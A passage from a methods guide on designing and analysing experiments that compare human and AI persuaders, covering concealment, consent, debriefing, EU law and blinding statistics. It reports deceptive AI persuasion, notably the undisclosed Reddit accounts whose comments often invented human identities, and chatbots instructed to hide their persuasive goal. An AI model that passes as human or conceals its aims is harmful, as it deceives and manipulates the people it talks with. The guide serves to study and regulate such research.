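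The researchers need a rule for what the persuader says if a recipient asks whether it is human, because an honest answer would end the concealment and a false one would be a lie. The simplest rule is for human and AI persuaders to give the same refusal, such as "I've been asked not to talk about myself", and return to the topic. Recipients can't infer anything from the refusal if they were told beforehand that their partner won't answer personal questions. The rule also stops an AI from inventing a childhood or a career, but it prevents human persuaders from telling their own stories.

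Researchers should test the rule in a pilot, because a model may say it is an AI despite its instructions. They should also read the model provider's terms. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) note in *How Far Did They Go?* that OpenAI's usage policies require disclosure when people are interacting with an automated system. Researchers should mark in the data any conversation in which a recipient asked the question, since it shows that the recipient was suspicious and when.

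### The four experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues

Hackenburg and colleagues applied many of these steps in four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. They analysed 18,978 conversations in which 295 human persuaders and a set of leading AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI tried to persuade 6,923 recipients. The researchers did not tell recipients whether their partner was a human or an AI, or ask them which it was.

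The AI's human opponents included ordinary people recruited online, the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, and debaters who had competed at world championships. In the second experiment, the debaters returned with a coaching tool that showed them their past results and what the AI would have said at key moments. The third used 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had had a median of about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The fourth measured real donations instead of attitudes, and the AI won again.

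In the three attitude experiments, each rating was the average of three 0–100 questions. Every stance included its drawbacks; one, for example, favoured the monarchy despite the expense to taxpayers and the lack of an elected head of state. Conversations lasted two to ten turns, and the recipient could end them after the second. Human persuaders and AI models were available during the same four-hour windows each day, so that a recipient could have a live partner of either kind.

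The AI models were more persuasive than each group of people. The canvassers moved agreement by 6.9 points compared with the control chat (95% interval 5.4 to 8.5), and the AI moved it by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did (4.3 to 7.5).

These estimates come from a statistical model that predicts the rating after the conversation from the rating before it, the issue, the arm and the number of conversations the recipient had already had. The model also lets each persuader and each recipient have their own average, which is necessary because the conversations are not independent. Recipients had 2.7 conversations on average, and a single persuader could take part in dozens.

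Using the same recipients repeatedly saves money but weakens concealment. A recipient who has met both a slow partner and one that instantly sends 300-word replies can compare the two directly, while a recipient who has met only one partner must judge its speed and style against people in general. A researcher who cares more about concealment than cost should use each recipient once, as Hackenburg and colleagues did for the donation experiment.

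Unequal speed can also affect who finishes. Between 3.5% and 5.0% of matched recipients left before giving a final rating, and in the first two experiments fewer left the AI and control arms than the human arms. The researchers checked how much this could have biased the results with Lee bounds, which discard either the most persuaded or the least persuaded people from the arm that kept more of its recipients, until both arms have the same completion rate. The AI's advantage remained above zero even at the lower bound.

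### Holding the AI to a human pace

The second experiment included the constrained AI, which had targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per message, based on the debaters in the first experiment. The software drew each delay from a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with its extremes cut off, so that the waits varied but stayed plausible.

Length was harder to control because the models followed instructions about it only loosely. Some habitually wrote more than the prompt asked for and others less. The researchers therefore aimed for the right average over the whole experiment and reset each model's target every day:

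Target for the day = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned sample already collected. The model's final average will be p × M plus (1 − p) times the average length of its remaining messages. Setting this equal to E and solving for the remaining messages' average length gives the formula.

Suppose a model has averaged 60 words after 40% of the sample has been collected. Its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. If it had still been averaging 60 words at the 80% mark, the target would have dropped to 15 words, and at 90% it would have been negative, so an error this large can be corrected only if it is caught early. The method also matches only the average, so recipients on different days can get longer or shorter messages from the AI, and a model's messages may still vary more or less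 than a person's. The AI ultimately averaged 55 words and 92 seconds.

These limits cut the AI's 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters to 0.0. They matched the two only per message, though, and the constrained AI's conversations were longer, averaging 6.4 turns compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters. The AI still wrote more in total unless the debaters' messages averaged about 75 words.

### Why matching changes the question

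The constraint made the AI seem more human, but it also removed most of its checkable claims. Researchers can't easily keep those claims while removing the cue that the AI is a machine. The unconstrained AI's messages averaged 294 words. At the debaters' pace of 51 words in 92 seconds, each would have taken nearly nine minutes to write, and the median conversation lasted only 14 minutes. An AI writing at its natural length would therefore have to type implausibly fast or send very few messages.

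Several results suggest that the constrained AI lost its advantage over human persuaders because it made fewer claims. Recipients rated it about 12 points lower than the unconstrained AI on argument strength and on how much they had learned, roughly twice the drop for enjoyment or for feeling understood. Across the human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the remaining gap between AI and human persuaders was less than 1.5 points and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

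The experiment didn't assign the number of claims at random, though, and conditions with more claims also differed in other ways, including who was writing. The constraint may also have changed whether recipients thought their partner was a human or a machine. If recipients give more weight to a partner they think is human, seeming more human would have helped the constrained AI, so the loss of claims must have reduced its lead by more than 4.1 points. If they defer to machines, the AI lost part of its lead because it no longer sounded like one. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because recipients never reported which they thought their partner was.

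The matched and unmatched arms therefore test different questions, and if a study reports only one arm, readers may wrongly use its result to answer the other question.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Unconstrained AI against a human | Who persuades more when each writes in its usual way and nobody says what it is? |
| Constrained AI against a human | Who persuades more with messages of similar length and speed? |
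| Unconstrained AI against constrained AI | How much does the AI lose at human length and speed, including any change in the believed source? |
| Unconstrained AI that says it is an AI against a human who says so | Who persuades more when both are open about what they are? |

The first and last rows matter most for forecasting how chatbots will affect public opinion, because chatbots in ordinary use won't be limited to typing 33 words a minute. The second row is more useful for judging whether an AI argues better than a person or just produces more text.

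An experiment could run the AI with only the delay, only the length limit, both, and neither, to show which restriction removes its lead over human persuaders. Another could have the humans send messages as long as the AI's, instead of shortening the AI's messages. Human persuaders could write and check long passages before the experiment, without AI help, and insert them during the chat. Recipients could be told that partners may use prepared material, so that a long message that arrives quickly could plausibly come from a human. Experimenters would have to replace the ban on pasting with controls on what people paste, but they could then test the AI without the delay or the length limit.

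### Lying, withholding and warning

Researchers can conceal the persuader's identity with or without recipients' agreement. The most intrusive method is to lie, as Chen and colleagues did when their chatbot claimed to be human and Ballot and colleagues did when they introduced theirs as a student or a journalist. Lying gives researchers the most control over who recipients think is persuading them, and it is necessary in studies of label effects that vary the label independently of the actual source. It also means that some people weigh a chatbot's advice about vaccines while believing that it comes from a trainee social worker.

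Withholding the persuader's identity is milder than lying about it, since everything the recipient reads about the persuader is true. But an imitation waiting room, deliberate typing errors and a human name all encourage recipients to think the persuader is human, without saying so. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of AI in romance scams, the AI partner went by the name Jairam. An ethics committee should therefore judge the whole set-up, and researchers should list these devices in their application, not just state that they will withhold the persuader's identity.

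Recipients can agree in advance to be deceived without knowing what the deception will be. The consent form for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* stated that the study required some deception, which the researchers would explain fully at the end. This warning respects people's choice better than silence does, but it makes them somewhat more suspicious.

A third possibility is to tell everyone that their partner may be a human or an AI, and that they will find out which afterwards. Recipients then consent to the concealment. The warning also gives them a common starting expectation, particularly if it states the true odds, whereas people who hear nothing rely on their own assumptions about online chats. However, the warning encourages recipients to try to work out what their partner is. Someone who spends the first few messages doing this has less attention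 left for the argument, and she may resist a persuader she would otherwise have trusted. Researchers could measure these effects by giving the warning to a random half of recipients.

Some researchers have decided against concealment. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), the researchers told participants in advance whether they would talk to a human or a bot, because they feared that people would otherwise spot the bot partway through and disengage. The concern is reasonable, since a participant who realises the truth mid-conversation has held two different beliefs about the source. But an open comparison combines the author effect with the label effect.

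The warning is the best default for a study that only needs recipients to be unsure of the source. It requires no false statement and still works if a recipient becomes suspicious. Researchers should lie only when their question requires recipients to hold a specific false belief.

### The Reddit experiment

All these methods assume that recipients know they are in a study. Recipients did not know this in an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts there between November 2024 and March 2025. The forum's moderators later released an archive of 1,532 comments from 33 accounts.

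The system was built to persuade and to pass as human. For each post, language models wrote 16 candidate replies, another model judged them in a tournament, and the software posted the winner after a random delay. In one condition, other models first inferred the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from earlier posts to tailor the reply. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments falsely claimed an identity for the writer, such as a profession or a personal history, which is a much greater deception than not labelling the comments as AI-written.

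The design had advantages as a test of persuasion. Users had no reason to please researchers they didn't know about, and they awarded a "delta", the forum's mark for a changed opinion, for their own reasons. But the users hadn't agreed to take part in research, to be persuaded by a machine, or to have their posts mined for their ethnicity and politics, and they had no way to withdraw.

Jaidka and Ahmed report that the experiment had already finished when the objections came, although people often describe it as discontinued. The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the study had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. Someone who had argued with one of the accounts in November therefore learned of the experiment about five months later. Reddit's chief legal officer called the conduct "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and all the accounts were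 banned. The principal investigator received a formal warning, and the paper describing the results became unavailable to the public.

Researchers could observe natural behaviour by recruiting forum users who agree to receive replies from unidentified humans and AIs over several months, without knowing which replies belong to the study. Knowing about the study would make the volunteers less like ordinary users, but each would have had the chance to refuse. Bystanders who read or join the threads would still need protection, so a private forum would be better than a public one.

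### What Article 50 requires

Concealment may also raise a legal question in the European Union. Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A provider is, roughly, anyone who develops a system and puts it into use under their own name, which can include a university team.

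The information must be clear and arrive no later than the first interaction, so a debriefing at the end is too late where the article applies. A notice that the partner "may be a human or an AI" is probably not enough either, because it doesn't tell the recipient which one the partner is.

Most research chatbots probably fall outside the article, because Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A chatbot that a university team builds for one experiment and then switches off seems to qualify. It usually runs on a commercial model that was not developed solely for research, but the Act distinguishes a model from the system built on it, so the chatbot can plausibly qualify even if the model does not. The Act's preamble adds that any other AI system used in research remains subject to the rules. A team that sends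 recipients to an existing public chatbot under a neutral name would therefore have a weak claim to the exclusion.

Companies have less freedom to run such experiments. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A firm that secretly tried a persuasive assistant on its customers would have trouble relying on either provision. Researchers with recipients in the EU should get legal advice before they settle on a design, especially if the chatbot might later become a product.

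The research exclusion does not depend on consent, so accounts like those on Reddit might have been exempt from Article 50 if it had applied at the time. An exemption would not have made the experiment acceptable, because under the Act's preamble research should still meet recognised ethical and professional standards. EU data protection law also has separate, stricter rules for information about people's ethnicity and political opinions.

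### Debriefing

A debriefing should tell recipients what their partner was, what it was trying to achieve and which of its claims were false. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* is a good model. In its first experiment, participants learned that the advisor had been an AI instructed to argue for particular answers, some of them wrong. They also received a list of every question they had answered with its correct answer, a chance to comment and an experimenter's email address. Without the list, someone told only that "some information was inaccurate" couldn't tell which of her new beliefs to drop.

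Policy debates have no single correct answer, but researchers can still correct factual errors. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated process to extract the checkable claims from every persuader's messages and verify them by web search. A study could use the same process to list the doubtful claims from each recipient's conversation, have a person check the list, and then send it to the recipient. Recipients in the human arm need these corrections too, since people also get facts wrong.

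Researchers should collect every answer about the partner before they reveal its identity. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, participants learned that their partner was an AI and then rated how convinced they had been that it was human. Hindsight can easily change such a rating, so the rating can't replace one given before the reveal.

Debriefing is harder to time when the study has several sessions or a follow-up. If researchers fully debrief recipients after the first conversation, recipients will know what to look for in the second, and any remaining persuasion may weaken before the follow-up can measure it. A long delay leaves people with false beliefs that the researchers gave them. Researchers can instead correct harmful factual errors at once, in every arm, and wait until after the last questionnaire to reveal whether the partner was a human or a machine. The follow-up then measures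 the persuasion that remains after correction, and researchers should state this in their report. The consent form should give the date of the full explanation, which researchers should also send to people who dropped out.

Recipients also need to decide what happens to their transcripts. Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example conversations, partly because people had often revealed personal details and partly because transcripts labeled with how much each person's beliefs changed could help someone train a more persuasive AI. Someone who thought she was confiding in a person may feel differently about what she said once she learns she was talking to a machine, so the debriefing should offer her the chance to withdraw her transcript.

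## Checking whether participants guessed the persuader's identity

Concealment can fail even when researchers follow every step. In the advisor experiment described earlier, the AI's replies arrived at a human pace, but nearly all recipients still recognised it as an AI. Researchers therefore have to ask recipients whether they thought the persuader was a human or an AI, and the wording and timing of the question affect how useful the answers are.

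### What to ask

Researchers can ask each recipient, "Who or what do you think your conversation partner was?" and offer three answers: "a human", "an AI" and "don't know". Without the third option, a recipient who has no idea must guess, and the researchers will count her guess as a belief.

A confidence rating from 0 to 100 distinguishes recipients who slightly suspect an AI from those who are certain. Researchers should then ask an open question about what gave them that impression. Answers such as "it replied instantly" or "there were no typos" point to cues that the researchers can remove before the next study. An answer such as "it knew so much about housing" points to a problem that is harder to fix, because it suggests that the arguments themselves shaped the recipient's guess.

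Researchers need to ask separate questions about the persuader's purpose and the study's hypothesis, such as "What was your partner trying to do?" and "What do you think this study is about?" These should come before the question about identity, because participants learn from that question that the persuader could have been an AI.

### When to ask

Asking recipients early to guess the persuader's identity puts them on the alert, as does warning them that their partner may be an AI. Asking after the final belief rating can't change that rating. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, debaters guessed in the exit survey, just before the researchers revealed the opponent's identity. The researchers had also said beforehand that the debaters' goal was to persuade, not to spot an AI.

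Answers collected late in an experiment have a different problem, which the clinical epidemiologist David Sackett raised about drug trials in *Measuring the success of blinding in RCTs* (2007). Patients who feel better tend to guess that they took the drug. If the drug works, more of the people taking it will feel better and guess correctly, even if nobody could tell the capsules apart. A high rate of correct guesses at the end may therefore mean that the blinding failed or that the treatment worked. Sackett preferred to check whether people could distinguish the treatments before a trial began. From 2001 until 2010, the CONSORT guideline included a request that researchers report how well their blinding worked.

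This objection is harder to deal with in a persuasion study, because the bias could go in either direction. Recipients who found the arguments impressive may conclude that only an AI could know so much, while those who liked the persuader may conclude that it was a person.

The best default is to ask every participant for a guess after the final rating and before the debriefing, and to ask a small random group after the first exchange as well. The early guesses show how well participants can identify the persuader from its opening, before the arguments have had much chance to persuade them. Comparing that group's belief change with everyone else's shows whether the early question interfered with persuasion. If it did, researchers can leave the group out of the main analysis. Following Sackett's advice, they can also show opening messages from both kinds of persuader to people outside the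 study and ask which kind wrote each message. The messages should appear at their original speed, since a plain transcript omits the timing.

### Two blinding indices

Suppose that 60% of recipients in the AI arm guess that their partner was an AI. They might have recognized that it was one, or they might just expect any chat partner to be an AI these days. The guesses from the human arm help to separate these explanations. A blinding index measures how far recipients' guesses about their arm depart from chance, and medical researchers mostly use two such indices.

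James, Bloch and colleagues (1996) introduced the older one in *An index for assessing blindness in a multi-centre clinical trial*. It combines both arms into a single number:

James's index = ½ [1 + D + (1 − D) × K]

D is the share of all recipients who answer "don't know". K compares the share of guesses that are wrong (observed) with the share that would be wrong if guesses were unrelated to the arm (expected): K = (observed − expected) / expected. The index is 0 if everyone guesses correctly, 0.5 if everyone guesses at random, and 1 if everyone answers "don't know".

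Bang, Ni and Davis (2004), in *Assessment of blinding in clinical trials*, proposed a separate index for each arm:

Bang's index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / everyone in the arm

The index runs from 1, when everyone guesses right, to −1, when everyone guesses wrong. It is 0 when the numbers of right and wrong guesses are equal. "Don't know" answers count in the denominator, so they move the index closer to 0.

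The following figures are invented, with 200 recipients in each arm.

| | Guessed AI | Guessed human | Didn't know | Bang's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI arm | 120 | 40 | 40 | (120 − 40) / 200 = 0.4 |
| Human arm | 100 | 60 | 40 | (60 − 100) / 200 = −0.2 |

For James's index, D is 80/400 = 0.2. Of the 320 people who guessed, 140 were wrong, a share of 0.4375. The expected share is 0.5, because the guessers divide equally between the arms. K is therefore (0.4375 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −0.125, and the index is ½ [1 + 0.2 + 0.8 × (−0.125)] = 0.55. That is slightly above the value for random guessing, so a reader who saw only this number would conclude that the blinding had held and would miss that guesses were mostly right in one arm and mostly wrong in the other.

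Bang's two values reveal this pattern, but only if one reads them together. The 0.4 alone looks like failed concealment, and the −0.2 alone looks like people who were successfully fooled. In fact recipients leaned towards "AI" in both arms. If they had leaned that way without being able to detect anything, the two indices would have been equal and opposite, such as 0.3 and −0.3. Both are 0.1 higher than that, and the extra 0.1 is real detection. In general:

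- Detection = half the sum of the indices = ½ [0.4 + (−0.2)] = 0.1
- Lean towards "AI" = half the difference = ½ [0.4 − (−0.2)] = 0.3

The raw percentages are consistent with that result. In the AI arm, 60% of participants said their partner was an AI, compared with 50% in the human arm, so having an AI partner raised the share by only 10 percentage points.

The standard error of Bang's index is √{[R + W − (R − W)²] / n}, where R and W are the shares of right and wrong guesses in an arm of n people. This gives 0.057 in the AI arm and 0.062 in the human arm. The standard error of the detection figure is half of √(0.057² + 0.062²), or 0.042. Its 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.02 to 0.18, which is too wide, even with 400 people, to distinguish almost no detection from a moderate amount.

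Neither index resolves Sackett's objection. If good arguments make people guess "AI", and the AI argues better, the detection figure will rise even if nothing in the disguise gave the AI away.

### How often recipients recognised the persuader

Debaters in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* correctly identified an AI opponent about three times in four. When the opponent was human, they were right 52.0% of the time (95% interval 47.3% to 56.7%), no better than chance.

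About 75% of debaters called GPT-4 an AI, while 48% called a human opponent one. This gap of about 27 points shows that debaters could partly tell humans from GPT-4. They were right about humans only half the time because they suspected an AI so readily.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, found a wider gap. (Earlier versions listed Philipp Schoenegger first, so many papers cite it under his name.) Participants took a ten-question quiz while a persuader argued in a chat window for one of two answers, sometimes the wrong one. The persuader was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for successful persuasion. Quiz takers knew the persuader could be "another human participant or an AI".

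Of the participants whose partner was Claude, 91% guessed that it was an AI. Of those with a human partner, 157 guessed a human and 161 guessed an AI, leaving out those who declined to answer. The share who guessed "AI" was therefore about 40 percentage points higher for Claude than for a human. In a second experiment with DeepSeek v3, 92% guessed that it was an AI.

Liu and colleagues had tried to make the models sound human by instructing them to write short, casual messages with occasional typos and missing punctuation. Claude still wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders, and its sentences were twice as long. The surface changes evidently did little to disguise the messages while their length still differed fivefold.

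### Comparing people who guessed differently

Comparing recipients who guessed "AI" with those who guessed "human" can't show whether beliefs about the source affect persuasion because, as in the debates with GPT-4, the guesses were not randomly assigned. For example, suppose 200 people talk to the same AI. Half of them find its arguments strong and shift by 12 points, and the other half find them weak and shift by 4. In the first half, 70% guess "AI", compared with 30% in the second. Those who guess "AI" then shift by (70 × 12 + 30 × 4) / 100 = 9.6 points on average, and those who guess "human" by (30 × 12 + 70 × 4) / 100 = 6.4. The gap is 3.2 points, even though what people believed about their partner had no effect on anyone.

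Statistical adjustment doesn't solve this. In some of the debates, GPT-4 had its opponent's age, politics and other personal details. The odds of increasing an opponent's agreement were 81% higher for this personalised version than for a human debater, and still 70% higher after the researchers adjusted for opponents' guesses. They concluded, plausibly, that the guesses could not explain the advantage. But the adjustment compares people who made the same guess in different arms. Among people who guessed that they had debated an AI, those who had debated a human probably met an unusually fluent one, while those who had debated GPT-4 may have seen its typical performance. Matching people on a guess they made after the debate can therefore create new differences between the arms.

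In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew the claim that personalised GPT-4 significantly outperformed the plain version (the p-value is 0.07, not 0.04). The changes they list do not affect the results on participants' guesses.

Liu and colleagues made a somewhat better comparison, because they looked only at quiz takers whose partner was human. These quiz takers split almost evenly between the two guesses, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the persuader's answer. Liu and colleagues warn that this check has little statistical power, and a rough calculation supports this. Individual rates of agreement with human persuaders had a standard deviation of 19.4 percentage points, so a 95% interval for the difference between groups of 157 and 161 would extend about 4.3 points either side of the estimate. Claude's lead over the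 human persuaders was 7.6 points, so quiz takers' beliefs about who was persuading them could account for a good part of it without this comparison detecting the effect.

Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, mainly on questions where it argued for the wrong answer, while human persuaders remained about as persuasive as before. If this happened only because people lost trust in a partner they took for a machine, those who mistook a human for an AI should also have become harder to mislead. They didn't, and Liu and colleagues tentatively attribute the decline to the models' style. It could also be a reaction to a partner that argued very confidently for answers the quiz takers knew to be wrong.

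### A label that told people what they already knew

Assigning the label at random avoids the problem with comparing guessers, but leaves open whether the label changed anyone's belief about the source. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) provide the clearest example in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They recruited 1,500 UK adults in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's disclosure rule for chatbots took effect. Each person rated one of 60 policy stances, discussed it for two to six rounds with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and then rated it again. The chatbot argued for the stance with facts and evidence, under instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. In every arm, the researchers presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign for the policy.

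The arms differed only in disclosure. In the first arm, recipients saw a plain chat window. In the second, they saw a card for at least ten seconds with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a statement that their partner was a chatbot, not a person. A banner repeated the message throughout the chat. In the third arm, the card also included a warning that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", the stance it would argue for, and the text of its instructions, including the one to hide its goal.

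| Arm | Recipients | Average shift, 0–100 scale | Said afterwards that the partner was an AI chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 509 | 12.6 | 98% |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 | 99% |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 497 | 6.3 | 99% |

The survey software displayed the disclosures, and the server that ran the chatbot never received the recipient's arm assignment. The persuader was therefore blind to the disclosure, which is easy to arrange with an AI but would be hard with a human.

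Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points (90% interval −1.97 to 2.08), after adjusting for starting attitudes and for the policy. They had planned an equivalence test of whether the effect was within 3.7 points of zero. A result passes this test at the usual 5% threshold if its 90% interval lies entirely within that range. This one would have passed even with a range of 2.1 points either side of zero, so it is much stronger evidence of a negligible effect than a non-significant difference alone.

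The last column of the table shows that almost everyone without a label already knew that they were talking to an AI, although a scan of the transcripts found no case in which the chatbot described itself as one unprompted. The label therefore corrected almost no false beliefs, and the experiment measured the effect of reminding people of something they knew. Its result does not show that people are equally persuaded by humans and machines. In the experiments of Gallegos and colleagues and of Boissin and colleagues, by contrast, some recipients of an AI's messages believed that a human had written them.

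The more usual check, asking whether people noticed the label, would not have revealed this. In the label arm, 97.8% remembered seeing the label, while 29.5% of those in the arm without one falsely remembered it. The arms therefore differed by 68 points in memory of the label but by about one point in believed source. The false memories are also a reason for caution about recall questions in general, since many people apparently infer that a label must have been there.

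The null result is still useful to regulators. If nearly everyone recognises a chatbot anyway, requiring it to identify itself is unlikely to make it less persuasive. But labels could affect how persuasive posts or articles are, because readers may not know that an AI was involved.

### Disclosing the purpose

Revealing the chatbot's purpose and instructions reduced the shift by 6.83 points compared with the AI label alone (95% interval 4.40 to 9.26). The estimated effect was a reduction on all 60 policies, but the statistical model pulls each policy's estimate towards the average, which makes such agreement more likely.

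Recipients who saw the purpose scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point scale of awareness that their partner had tried to persuade them. They also rated the conversation as more manipulative, felt less warmly towards the chatbot and reported arguing against it more in their heads, but they were not significantly angrier. In their messages, 15.5% openly disagreed at least once, about twice the share in the other arms. They wrote slightly more messages than people with no disclosure (3.4 compared with 3.0), so they had not simply given up on the conversation.

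The disclosure told participants both that the chatbot's goal was to change their minds and that somebody had told it to hide this, so the experiment can't show which part mattered. Learning that the chatbot was told to hide its goal might make people distrust it even if they would otherwise have accepted the goal.

Some of the reduction could also be a demand effect. A person who has just read that a chatbot will try to change her opinion may report less change than she experienced, to avoid looking gullible. The extra disagreement during the chat suggests that people really resisted the arguments, but it doesn't show how much of the 6.83-point reduction came from resistance and how much from underreporting.

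Everyone in this experiment knew the persuader's identity, and the results depended on whether they also knew its purpose. Researchers who blind a study therefore have reason to measure participants' beliefs about the persuader's purpose as carefully as their beliefs about its identity. Two studies that hide identity equally well could still get different results if participants in one can tell sooner what the persuader wants.

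### Correcting for labels that people disbelieve

Labels often change only some recipients' beliefs about who the persuader was. Suppose researchers label the same AI's messages as coming from an AI for some people and from a human for others, and the AI label reduces the average shift in belief by 2 points. Afterwards, 75% of people who saw the AI label think the persuader was an AI, as do 35% of people who saw the human label. The label changed what 40% of recipients believed about the source, and the other 60% would have believed the same thing under either label.

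If the label affects persuasion only by changing the believed source, it makes no difference to that 60%. The whole average effect must come from the 40%, so 0.40 × their effect = −2, and:

Effect of believing the persuader is an AI = label effect / difference in believed source = −2 / 0.40 = −5 points

Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate. It keeps every recipient in their randomly assigned group, whereas Ballot and colleagues dropped people who doubted their label.

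The correction also assumes that the "AI" label doesn't make anyone believe the persuader is human. The −5 applies only to people whose belief the label changed. People who would recognise an AI under any label may respond differently.

The most doubtful assumption is that the label acts only through the believed source. An AI label may also lead participants to guess that the study is about AI, or to write in a way that changes the AI's replies. Suppose such a side effect accounts for 1 of the 2 points. Then the effect of the belief is −1 / 0.40 = −2.5, half the corrected estimate of −2 / 0.40 = −5. Dividing by 0.40 multiplies any such side effect by 2.5.

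The correction also multiplies the uncertainty. If the label effect of −2 has a 95% interval from −3.6 to −0.4, the corrected interval runs from about −9 to −1. Careless answers also inflate the corrected effect. If a tenth of recipients answer the question about the source at random, the measured difference falls from 0.40 to 0.36 and the corrected effect grows from −5 to −5.6, even though persuasion has not changed.

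Rauchfleisch and Jungherr applied the same method to their purpose disclosure, using memory of the disclosure instead of the believed source. In the arm that received it, 79.1% remembered it, and 1.4% of those who had seen only the AI label wrongly claimed to. Their estimate for this comparison was −6.66 points, and dividing it by the difference of 0.777 gives a corrected effect of −8.57. The denominator is large enough to keep the result stable, but the correction assumes that the disclosure affected only people who remembered it. That may not hold, because a person could read the disclosure, resist the chatbot for ten minutes and then fail to recall it in the final questionnaire. If that happened often, −8.57 overstates the size of the effect.

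The correction fails for their AI label. The difference in believed source between the label arm and the unlabelled arm is about 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01, and dividing the label effect by it gives 0.06 / 0.01 = 6 points. This seems to show that people are considerably more persuaded by a source they believe to be an AI, even though the label had practically no effect. The 95% interval for the label effect, about −2.4 to 2.5 points, becomes roughly −240 to 250 points on a scale that has only 100.

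That interval is still too narrow, because it treats the 0.01 difference as exact. With about 500 people in each arm, the difference has a standard error of nearly 0.008, so the true difference could easily be zero, which would leave the ratio undefined. Dividing by the 68-point difference in memory of the label instead would give a precise estimate of 0.09 points, but it wouldn't measure the effect of changing people's minds about the source, because people can remember a label without believing it.

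Researchers should report the difference between arms in believed source, with its interval, before they divide by it. If the difference is close to zero, they need a different experiment, such as one with a more convincing disguise or a label that contradicts what recipients would otherwise assume. They can usually detect this problem before the main study by running a pilot in which a hundred people per arm say who or what they think the source is.

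## Establishing that a person's belief changed

The experiments described so far treat a change in a person's rating as a change in belief. But ratings can also change because of how researchers chose participants or worded questions. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) checks several such explanations for one of the best-known findings on AI persuasion, that a short conversation with an AI can weaken belief in a conspiracy theory.

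In two experiments with 2,193 American participants in the final samples, each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. An AI model condensed these answers into one statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). After a conversation in which an AI argued against the theory, they rated the same statement again. Average confidence fell by 10.9 points in the first experiment, which used GPT-4, and by 14.6 points in the second, which used GPT-5.2.

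### Regression to the mean and the choice of control

When researchers recruit people who rate a belief highly, the group's average rating will usually be lower the second time, even if nothing happens in between. People's ratings vary a little from one occasion to the next, so a group chosen for high ratings includes some people who rated the belief higher than they usually would. Their next ratings will tend to be closer to their usual level. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

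If ratings are equally spread out on both occasions, its expected size follows from a simple formula:

Expected second rating = m + r × (first rating − m)

Here m is the population average and r is the correlation between two ratings with no persuasion in between. If m is 60 and r is 0.8, people who first answer 85 will average 60 + 0.8 × 25 = 80 the second time. Without a control arm, a study of these people would show a 5-point fall that no argument caused.

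Costello and colleagues kept only people who rated their theory at 50 or above, so regression to the mean could have affected their results. In the second experiment, a control group therefore talked to an AI about cats and dogs, firefighters or the medical system. Their confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 1.4 points, compared with 14.6 in the persuasion group. After adjustment for first ratings, the difference was 13.1 points (95% interval 9.7 to 16.5). Regression to the mean was probably small because the cut-off removed only 126 people, so it did not select strongly for unusually high ratings. The first experiment had no control group, so its 10.9-point fall may include some drift, though this does not affect comparisons between its groups.

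A control activity can itself change beliefs. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) encouraged young Americans to follow particular social media creators during the 2024 election campaign. One group followed creators who posted progressive political content, and a placebo group followed creators who almost never mentioned politics. The placebo group became more conservative than people who received nothing, perhaps because its members spent more time on social media while right-leaning content was prominent. Comparing only with the placebo group would therefore have made the political creators look more persuasive than comparing with the people who received nothing. Researchers who suspect a similar problem can add a second control arm with no conversation.

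In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Gemini 3 Pro tried to move people towards one side of a choice about public policy, investments or health supplements. Control participants turned over information cards that favoured one side, rather than having a neutral chat.

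Comparing the conversation with such a control shows what it adds to one-sided reading. Suppose belief shifts by 12 points after an AI conversation, 9 after reading the cards and 2 after a neutral chat. The AI's effect is 10 points compared with the neutral chat but 3 compared with the cards. The 3-point difference shows whether a chatbot is more influential than a leaflet, while the 10-point difference shows how far the chatbot moves people.

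The card control also makes results depend on how persuasive the cards are. In the health studies, one version of the AI strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. The AI may still have influenced people, because the health cards, which claimed to quote reviews from focus groups, were more effective than the cards on the other topics. If the studies had also included a neutral arm, the researchers could have told whether the AI was weak or the cards were strong.

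### When the first rating affects the second

Asking people to rate their belief before the conversation may change the result. *Repeated Measures Designs in Survey Experiments* lists the traditional worries: the first question may draw people's attention to the topic, make them want to appear consistent, or reveal what the researchers are looking for.

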